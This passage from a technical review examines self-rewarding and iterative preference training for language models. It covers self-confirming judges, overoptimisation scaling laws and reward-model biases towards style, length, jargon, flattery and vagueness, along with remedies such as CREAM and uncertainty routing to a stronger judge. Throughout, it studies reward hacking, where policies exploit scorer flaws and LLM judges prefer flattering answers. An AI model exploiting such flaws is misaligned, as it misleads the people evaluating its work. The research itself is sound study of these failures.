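| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

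At 72.1%, the corrupted labels hardly affected answer quality at first. Quality fell sharply only later, and only when the judge had also learned from those labels. The first update evidently damaged the model's judging more than its answers. This is the clearest evidence of self-confirmation, because the runs differed only in their judge after the shared update. The pattern was similar when the researchers manipulated the training prompts instead of the labels. Both runs lost quality in the first round, but only the one with the changing judge kept declining.

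The researchers explain this through the weights that answering and judging share. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the judge's loss (its error on a set of judgments) by roughly

$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{answer}},\, g_{\text{judge}}\rangle$$

where $g_{\text{answer}}$ is the gradient that trains the answers and $g_{\text{judge}}$ the gradient of the judge's loss. With accurate labels the two gradients tend to point in similar directions, so learning to answer better also improves judging. If the labels are bad enough to turn the answer gradient against the judge's, each step makes the judge worse. The proof covers one small step, and the researchers do not prove that a whole run must collapse.

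In ordinary training, without corrupted labels, final answer quality was slightly lower with the frozen judge (91.5%) than with the changing one (92.2%). The frozen judge's fidelity stayed at 84.8%, while the changing judge's rose to 91.1%. This supports the original argument for self-rewarding, that a model can become a better judge as it learns, though the benefit here was less than a point of answer quality. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference that small could be chance, but the 12.8-point fall is much less likely to be.

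A frozen judge also keeps missing the same kinds of errors. In Zhou's experiment, the original judge accepted most of the trained policy's wrong answers, so freezing it would probably not have prevented the inflation. Freezing looks safest when the judge is already fairly accurate and the policy makes few mistakes.

*J-Zero* (2026) found a different problem with frozen judges. Once the policy reached the limit of what the judge could evaluate, the rewards no longer separated good responses from bad ones. With a judge that kept learning, the policy improved through ten rounds, but that judge was a separate reward model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the policy's updates did not change its weights. The danger in Zhu and colleagues' experiment therefore seems to come from letting the policy's own training change the judge, rather than from updating the judge at all.

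### What the theory guarantees

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a weak starting model. Their model scores each response without a judging prompt, using the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that response. The "optimal" response is the one with the highest probability. The proof therefore guarantees that the model will settle on its most probable response, whether or not that response is correct.

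The 70/20/10 example shows the difference. If each answer is a single response and $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, is 1, the exact solution to the RLHF problem is easy to compute. It multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which with this reward squares the probability, and then rescales. After one round, the common wrong answer has 91% of the probability and the right answer 7%. After two rounds they have 99.3% and 0.7%. By the theory's standard the training has succeeded, because nearly all the probability is now on the answer that was most likely at the start.

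The formal result bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

$$P\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right)$$

$T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ is the number of examples in each. $\kappa_0$ measures how weak the starting model is. It is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's favourite response, so if that probability is 1% for every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 100. Only the last term contains $\kappa_0$, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 examples per round and $c = 0.01$, each extra round divides it by about 3.3. By contrast, Fu and colleagues show that a single round fails in the worst case with probability at least on the order of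 $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, leaving out the terms for the size of the model class.

The proof needs three assumptions. The class of models must contain the ideal solution to the training problem. The favourite response must have a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt in every round, and it must lead the runner-up by a fixed margin $\gamma$. These conditions are plausible for short answers but hard to meet for ordinary text. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. With $c$ that small, the bound guarantees very little for 10,000 examples.

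The theory agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that coupling strengthens both right and wrong updates. Self-rewarding makes a model more consistent, which improves accuracy if the answers it favours are mostly right. Fu and colleagues note that the early rounds do not fit any external preference.

### Fixes that keep the self-judge

One approach is to make the policy learn less from labels that may be unreliable. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use disagreement between successive versions of the model as a warning sign. The current model and the previous one each rank five responses to a prompt, using the DPO-implied reward instead of a judging prompt. Five responses make ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. CREAM converts this to a consistency of (0.6 + 1) /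 2 = 0.8 and averages the result over all prompts to get a weight $C$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CREAM}} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed DPO}}$$

where reversed DPO swaps the chosen and rejected responses. This is equivalent to the PSO loss with the same preference strength for every pair. With $C = 0.8$, training stops pushing once the policy's implicit preference for the chosen response reaches 0.8.

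Wang and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion parameters on five sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The table shows average accuracy after two rounds of preference training.

| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 80.24% | 49.35% |
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.71% | 40.08% |
| CREAM with a fixed weight | 81.29% | 49.95% |
| CREAM | 83.37% | 50.51% |
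| External reward model, with help from task labels | 82.12% | 59.35% |

Plain self-rewarding lowered Llama-2's score by nine points, and CREAM prevented the loss. Most of this protection came from simply softening the labels, since a fixed weight chosen by search did nearly as well as the measured consistency. The measured consistency mattered more for Llama-3. CREAM scored slightly higher than the external reward model on Llama-3 but almost nine points lower on Llama-2. A weak model seems to benefit more from outside labels than from better use of its own.

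However, models can rank responses consistently and still be wrong. If the previous and current models have both learned that the medicine is safe, they will rank the responses in the same way and CREAM will treat the ranking as reliable. SCIR's agreement filter has the same limitation, so it might miss a shared preference for longer answers, and answers did double in length in that experiment. In Zhu and colleagues' safety test, CREAM slowed the collapse of Llama-3.2-3B but did not stop it. Answer quality fell from 88.6% to 56.4% with CREAM and to 45.4% with plain self-rewarding.

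Zhu and colleagues instead limit how much policy training can change the judge. Before each round, their method calculates which weight changes would most directly alter the judge's verdicts on 16 sample answers. During training, it halves the component of each update in those directions. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's final quality from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below the starting point, and lowered that of the three stronger models by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The method cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones. In ordinary training with Llama-3.1-8B, slightly more of what it removed would have improved the judge than harmed it.

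Another option is to have the judge solve the problem before it evaluates an answer. In Zhou's test, a judge prompted to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. Zhou then used a stricter judge to provide the training reward. It solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only answers that exactly matched its own. Over two rounds, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy did not improve.

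This worked so well partly because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, unable to reason at length, solved about 20%. In an ordinary loop the two would be closer in ability, and a judge that had learned the wrong fact about the medicine would give the same wrong answer as the policy. On programming problems, answering first made a weak 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most open-ended writing.

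In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the correct answers to just 1% of the prompts stabilised training and prevented the late collapse.

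## How reward models fail on unfamiliar responses

An external reward model prevents self-confirmation because it does not change as the policy trains. But it was trained on one set of responses, and each round of training makes the policy's responses less like them. In later rounds, the reward model ranks more out-of-distribution text, where its scores are less reliable.

### Why selection makes the errors worse

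A response can get the top score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds more common. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers end with a vague summary, and the reward model overrates these answers so much that one of them gets the top score whenever any are present. With four responses per prompt, the chosen response has the summary on 19% of prompts ($1 - 0.95^4$). The table shows what happens if the policy learns to copy its chosen responses exactly. The last column gives the share of random pairs in which only one answer has the summary.

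| Stage | Answers with the summary | Pairs in which the summary decides the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 19% | 30% |
| After round 2 | 56% | 49% |
| After round 3 | 96% | 7% |

A developer who tests the reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset sees something like the first row, where the flaw affects few pairs. The loop depends on accuracy for pairs from the current policy. The difference between the two can be called the on-policy gap:

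$$\text{gap}_k = \text{accuracy on pairs like the training data} - \text{accuracy on pairs from } \pi_k$$

If the reward model ranks 85% of held-out pairs correctly but only 65% of pairs from $\pi_k$, the policy after $k$ rounds, the gap is 20 points. Unfamiliar text may not explain all of this gap, because a policy's answers to one prompt are often close in quality and therefore hard to rank.

The gap can also close while the answers get worse. After round 3, nearly every answer has the vague summary, so the summary rarely determines which answer in a pair the reward model prefers, and the model's accuracy recovers. Measuring accuracy is therefore not enough. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends checking whether the policy improves on independent tests and watching for responses with unusually high rewards but little independent support.

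*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, fitting it to the starting policy's responses generally doesn't give the best fit for a later policy's responses, even with unlimited training data. This is because training trades accuracy on rare responses for accuracy on common ones.

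Scorers with similar benchmark results can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two scorers that write out their judgments and did about equally well on three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily during training with both, but the policy trained with RRM-32B became much worse at general tasks, science, coding and following instructions.

Some scorers do remain reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a calibrated judge to train Qwen3-1.7B on questions with known answers, and compared the reward with each response's actual correctness for all 25,600 responses. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. This result is encouraging, but 100 steps is a short run, and most self-improvement prompts have no known answer.

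### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard description of overoptimisation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then used a smaller model to pick the best of $n$ responses and scored the chosen response with the large one.

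They measured how far selection moves the policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the response's new probability divided by its old one. For best-of-$n$ selection it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, in units called nats. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the true reward follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ sets how quickly quality improves at first and $b$ how quickly the reward model's errors undo the improvement. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the slope is $1 - 0.5d$, so the true reward peaks at $d = 2$. That is a divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-$n$ selection reaches at between 147 and 148 responses. The reward falls back to its starting level at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million.

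Self-improvement loops usually draw far fewer responses per prompt, but the effect of selection compounds over rounds. If the policy learns to match the distribution of its best-of-four responses exactly, picking the best of four again is equivalent to picking the best of 16 from the original policy. The third and fourth rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 64 and the best of 256.

| Round | Equivalent to best of | True reward, $b = 0.25$ | True reward, $b = 0.5$ |
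|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 256 | 1.00 | −0.14 |

With the better reward model, four rounds achieve nearly all of the available gain. With the worse one, quality is already falling in round 2, and by round 4 the policy is worse than at the start. The calculation is rough, because DPO doesn't copy the chosen responses exactly and also pushes the policy away from the rejected ones. But it shows why the number of safe rounds depends so much on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that $b$ fell smoothly as reward models got larger.

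The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, $d(a - b \log d)$. Random noise in the scores would slow the gain in true reward but, under their assumptions, would not reverse it. They therefore attribute the decline mainly to out-of-distribution failures. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping.

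### Overoptimisation in DPO and with newer reward models

DPO shows the same pattern without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. When the penalty for drifting was weak, the 6.9B models usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately. Correcting the loss for length did not prevent the decline, so verbosity was not the whole cause.

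These runs used a fixed set of preference pairs. The fresh pairs in Iterative DPO should help, but the external reward model labels them, so any errors it makes end up in the new labels.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely go with a given amount of preference data. A 70B reward model stood in for people, and the researchers trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain over the starting policy is at most

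$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among responses, $K$ is the divergence in nats and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, because going further risks overoptimisation. Doubling the data therefore supports only $\log 2$, or about 0.69, more nats. For best-of-$n$ selection, that is roughly enough to double $n$.

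More labels of the same kind thus help, but slowly. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because plain $\log M$ fit the results for the smallest reward model almost as well. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training a new one.

### Style and correctness on RM-Bench

Reward models often score presentation instead of quality. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024), a reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition got 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but only lowered its score to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66.

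The benchmark has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each comes with a good response and a bad one, and each response has three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown formatting. Pairing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The good response has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the bad response is more elaborate in the three hard ones. Random guessing would score 50% at each difficulty level.

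| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The Skywork model had the best average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, yet it scored below chance on the hard split. On hard mathematics it scored 28.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. NVIDIA's 340B model gave largely overlapping correctness ratings to right and wrong responses in mathematics and code, even though it rates correctness and verbosity separately, which should help it tell the two qualities apart.

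A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits, so a high score on the hard split alone doesn't show that a model ignores style. SOLAR scored higher on the hard split than on the easy one, which suggests a bias towards plain answers.

The two Gemma results, from *Patterning in Practice*, show that ordinary training on an open Skywork dataset still produces a strong style bias in 2026. The newer Skywork-V2 models are much more resistant to this bias, but their developers trained them on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, which most teams could not easily do.

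Some evidence suggests that the hard split predicts how the policy will behave. Liu and colleagues compared four policies trained with different reward models, and the policies whose reward models scored higher on hard chat questions relied less on style. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench scores correlated with policy performance at 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Both figures are imprecise because the comparison covered only four reward models. The hard pairs also exaggerate the problem somewhat, because answers from a single policy usually differ less in style than the answers in these pairs.

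### Length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Features other than length and formatting also mislead reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote responses to add more of it, then rewrote the results to take it out again. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so its versions differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

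Four reward models, all trained on 2024 Skywork data, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. They agreed with people most often on structure, because people usually preferred lists too.

The LLM judges GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar problems, and their preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often. Replacing a reward model with a judge could therefore make a policy more flattering without making it less vague.

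The reward models seem to have exaggerated small patterns in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, human labellers preferred the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response used it. The figure for structure was 65.5%. On the test pairs, the five features correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. *Patterning in Practice* describes the same process for length. In open preference datasets, the longer response wins 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward.

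### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

The most direct remedy is to retrain the reward model on human comparisons of the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final true reward is $b\,d \log k$ higher than with a single round. With $b = 0.25$ and $d = 2$, two rounds add 0.35, four add 0.69 and eight add 1.04, so each extra round adds less than the one before. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round.

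Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds of PPO, again with a large reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank and true reward rose over the rounds. With most versions of the method, however, the gains flattened after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models at most 160 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

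Policies that had overoptimised early often failed to recover when training continued from them, even with a better reward model. Restarting each round from the SFT model was more robust, though it limited how far each round could optimise the policy. Xu and colleagues' version of Iterative DPO also restarts from the SFT model, so it may be partly protected in the same way.

Updating the reward model with fresh human labels removes only one kind of independence. The model is no longer fixed, so the same score may mean different things in different rounds. The larger drawback is that every round needs new human comparisons.

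### Retraining alongside the policy

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) avoided that cost by having the reward model label its own new training data. The policy generated 64 responses to each prompt, a first reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers trained a second reward model on these pairs and the original human-labeled ones. This raised accuracy on held-out human comparisons by up to about 2.3%, compared with roughly 1% from doubling the human data.

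The gain is useful, but the new labels add no information about what people want. If the first reward model overrates vague summaries, it will pick them as the best responses, and the next reward model, trained on those labels, will learn to overrate them too. This is self-confirmation inside the reward model, even though the policy only supplies the responses. Pace and colleagues prove that if the first reward model's preference probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$, then with enough responses per prompt, a pair has the right label with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. The assumption must also hold for unfamiliar responses, where it is least likely to be true. One of their optional filters helps by discarding responses that the policy was unlikely to write.

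A more cautious method is to train the policy against every plausible reward model instead of the single best one. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, collects new preference labels in each round and then looks for the policy

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_k}\ \big[J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_{k-1}, r)\big]$$

where $J(\pi, r)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ under reward model $r$, and $\mathcal{R}_k$ contains all the reward models that fit the collected labels nearly as well as the best one. Suppose two of them fit equally well, and a change towards longer answers gains 2 points under one and loses 1 point under the other. The method counts the change as a loss of 1 and avoids it. Another part of the method collects labels on responses where the reward model is most uncertain, which can show which of the two was right.

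Jia proves that the total shortfall from the best possible policy grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. The proof assumes that some reward model in the class matches true preferences exactly, which rules out the mismatch that causes problems in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*. A practical version with neural networks beat earlier preference-optimisation methods on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The labels can still come from outside, but the reward model is less independent of the policy because it changes throughout the run and its training objective depends directly on the current policy. Using ensembles of reward models is a similarly cautious approach, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is among the studies discussed in a later section.

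### Correcting the training data

Developers can also reduce known biases before the run starts. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given bias and had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected response. Fine-tuning on these pairs teaches the reward model not to prefer a worse answer because, for example, it contains more jargon. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

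| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The two increases probably come from overcorrection, since the reward models already chose flattering responses less often than people did before the fine-tuning, and structured ones about as often. With only 100 human-judged pairs per feature, changes this small could also be due to chance. RewardBench scores barely changed, but this is weak reassurance because the benchmark no longer separates good scorers well.

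*Patterning in Practice* reweights the existing pairs instead of adding new ones. It estimates how each pair affects the reward model's errors on RM-Bench, weights the pair accordingly, and retrains the reward model. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, but easy accuracy fell by 14.0 and normal accuracy by 1.5 (see the last two rows of the earlier table). The reward model thus relied less on style without getting better at finding mistakes. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, because the method used RM-Bench to set the weights. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%. The same weights also reduced style bias in smaller and larger Gemma models, which suggests that the bias comes partly from the data.

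Correcting the data preserves all three kinds of independence, but developers can correct only the biases they have thought to test for. A policy may learn to exploit others after several rounds.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The remaining option is to leave the reward model unchanged and add a KL penalty that discourages the policy from drifting from the reference model. In both RLHF and DPO, $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. This doesn't reduce the reward model's independence, but it doesn't correct its errors either.

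In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Policies trained with and without it had about the same true reward at any given divergence, but those trained with it stopped at a smaller divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer could get the same benefit by testing each round's policy on independent labels and keeping the best one.

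A penalty also offers less protection in an iterative loop if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round but not in total. Keeping the original SFT model as the reference does limit the total, but it restricts good changes along with bad ones, because the penalty measures only how much the policy has changed. An estimate of the reward model's uncertainty could be more selective, since it might identify which comparisons need a second judgment.

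## Sending uncertain comparisons to the judge

If a reward model can estimate which comparisons are unfamiliar, a developer can use its quick scores for the familiar ones and send only the rest to a slower judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a router that does this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. (They are a different team from the one behind Iterative DPO.) The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the outside judge was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The researchers trained the policy with online reinforcement learning, which scores the policy's newest responses during training, rather than with DPO.

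### The routing algorithm

For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses (four in the experiments).
2. A pairwise reward model reads every pair in both orders and outputs a reward difference and an uncertainty.
3. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold, the router keeps the reward model's difference.
4. If it is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses on six criteria, such as correctness and safety, and names a winner or a tie. The router converts this verdict into a reward difference.
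5. Each response gets an advantage, which is its average difference from the other responses. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The uncertainty comes from a technique called a spectral-normalised Gaussian process. The reward model represents each pair as a list of numbers, $\phi$, and a matrix $\Sigma$ records which kinds of pair the training data covered. With $g$ as the raw reward difference and $\lambda$ as a scaling constant, the outputs are

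$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad p = g/u$$

The uncertainty $u$ is close to 1 for pairs like the training data and grows as pairs differ more from it. Dividing by $u$ shrinks doubtful predictions, so a raw difference of 0.42 with an uncertainty of 1.40 becomes 0.3. The method needs only one model, whereas an ensemble needs several. It hardly affected accuracy, as the reward model scored 87.3% on RewardBench, against 87.7% for an ordinary version trained on the same 6,766 human-labelled pairs.

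### Missing data and real disagreement

A reward model may predict a 50% preference because people are split, or because its training data contained nothing similar. If half of readers prefer one birthday poem and half prefer another, a prediction of 50% is correct and a judge can't improve it. But if the model predicts 50% for two letters about Welsh property law because it wasn't trained on any like them, a judge with knowledge of the subject could help. Statisticians call real disagreement aleatoric uncertainty and missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty. The router uses only epistemic uncertainty, $u$.

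*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) applies the same distinction to choosing which of a judge's labels human experts should check. It treats a correct prediction that annotators disagree as error-free, so an expert's time would be better spent checking other labels.

A simpler router could use the gap between two scores. *WildReward* (2026) reports that discarding pairs with small gaps raised its reward model's accuracy to 87% on the half that remained. But this router would send both the poems and the letters to the judge, because both pairs have small gaps.

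Xu and colleagues used a pairwise model because uncertainty is harder to define for scores of single responses. Only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores matter, so two reward models can agree completely about a comparison while their scores for each response are 4 points apart, and that difference could be mistaken for uncertainty. A pairwise model avoids this by predicting the gap itself. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, instead uses a training penalty that keeps scores centred on zero. A developer could also measure how much an ensemble disagrees about the gap rather than the scores.

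### How much one verdict can weigh

Suppose the policy writes three responses and the uncertainty threshold is 1.35. The reward model prefers A to B by 0.8, A to C by 0.3 and C to B by 0.2. (A pairwise model's differences don't have to add up.) Only the A–C comparison, with an uncertainty of 1.40, exceeds the threshold, so it goes to the judge, which prefers C.

The router has to convert this verdict into a number. If it treats the judge as 99% confident, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a difference of $\log(0.99/0.01)$, or 4.60. A's advantage then falls from (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55 to (0.8 − 4.60)/2 = −1.90, and C's rises from −0.05 to 2.40.

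| Response | Reward model alone | Verdict counted as 4.60 | Verdict counted as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | −1.90 | −0.60 |
| B | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| C | −0.05 | 2.40 | 1.10 |

The single verdict moves A from first place to last. Together, the three comparisons rank C first, A second and B third. But the averages put A below B, even though the reward model was confident that A was better and the judge never compared the two. In this example, any verdict worth more than 1.8, or about 86% confidence, puts A below B.

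In the actual training run, Xu and colleagues counted each verdict as 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence. This is much smaller than 4.60, but A still ranks last. A DPO loop that ranked responses by these averages would use C as the chosen response and A as the rejected one, when it should reject B.

### Accuracy and policy quality

The table compares routing by uncertainty with sending the same number of randomly selected pairs to the judge. The hard RM-Bench pairs are those in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

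| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Uncertain pairs to judge | Random pairs to judge | All pairs to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (42.5% routed) | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench (44.1% routed) | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs only | 44.9% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 78.9% |

On RewardBench, the router achieved 86% of the improvement available from the judge while sending the judge 42.5% of the pairs. On the hard RM-Bench pairs, it achieved only 60% of the available improvement. In RewardBench's ordinary chat category, the combination beat both scorers, reaching 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for the reward model and 95.5% for the judge.

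The gains in policy quality were much smaller. The next table shows win rates for the lowest and highest routing rates tested, after one pass through about 19,500 prompts.

| Source of rewards | Pairs sent to judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 24.5% | 22.31% |
| Reward model alone | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% |
| Random routing | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% |
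| Uncertainty routing | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% |
| Random routing | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% |
| Uncertainty routing | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% |

On Arena-Hard, the reward model alone accounts for 3.6 of the 5.3 points gained. Routing 18.3% of pairs to the judge added the other 1.7 points, but the margins of error are about two points either way, so this gain could be due to chance. Randomly routing 6.4% of pairs even scored below the run without a judge. The router beat random routing at all three thresholds on both benchmarks, which is better evidence in its favour. GPT models judged these benchmarks and may share some preferences with DeepSeek-R1, which would favour the runs that used it.

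The researchers did not train a policy with the judge evaluating every pair, so it is unclear how much the router lowered quality by reducing calls to the judge.

The policy's responses were also closer to the reward model's training data than the benchmark pairs were. A threshold of 1.30 sent 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to the judge but only 9.0% of the comparisons made while training the policy. The training share could rise over several rounds as the policy moves further from the reward model's data.

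### What each scorer costs

Scoring all of RewardBench took 107 seconds with the reward model alone, 609 seconds with 42.5% of pairs sent to the judge, and 1,113 seconds with the judge on every pair. The roughly tenfold difference between the reward model and the judge mostly reflects a limit on requests rather than computation, because the service hosting DeepSeek-R1 accepted only 200 requests a minute. At that rate, the benchmark's 2,985 pairs need almost 15 minutes, or about 80% of the judge's total time.

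The two routers can be compared fairly at nearly equal times. Uncertain pairs took the judge longer than random ones, presumably because they were harder. Even so, the uncertainty router scored 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random routing scored 89.1% in 541 seconds.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* measures more cleanly how much time written reasoning adds, because it uses one Qwen3-8B model as both scorers. The model takes 0.12 seconds to give a single-token verdict and 27 seconds when it reasons first, about 230 times as long. Routing cut the average time per pair by only 27%, because the model still wrote out its reasoning for 61% of the pairs.

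As inference gets cheaper, there is less reason to limit how many comparisons go to the judge. Xu and colleagues' training run had about 117,000 comparisons. At 200 requests a minute, judging all of them would take nearly ten hours, while judging 18.3% takes less than two. With ten times the request limit, the full set would take about an hour. Speed matters even less in Iterative DPO, where the scorer can label a whole round's responses in parallel before training starts. If the judge is affordable and more accurate, as DeepSeek-R1 was on RM-Bench, sending it every pair is simpler and probably better.

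Using both scorers may still improve accuracy. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively correct answers, the fast verdict in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* was right and the reasoned one wrong on 18.1% of pairs, and the reverse happened on 25.7%. A perfect router would have scored 90.3%, but the actual one scored 73.0%, so most of the potential gain remains unrealized.

### When the reward model is confidently wrong

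The router can correct only the mistakes that the reward model is uncertain about, and unfamiliar text is just one source of mistakes. If a reward model has learned to overrate jargon from its training data, a response full of jargon may look familiar to it. This probably explains part of the weaker result on hard RM-Bench pairs. The reward model did worse than guessing on them, so style was systematically misleading it. When the router sent only the most uncertain 2% of RM-Bench pairs to the judge, accuracy on the hard pairs was 45.5%, compared with 45.6% for random routing.

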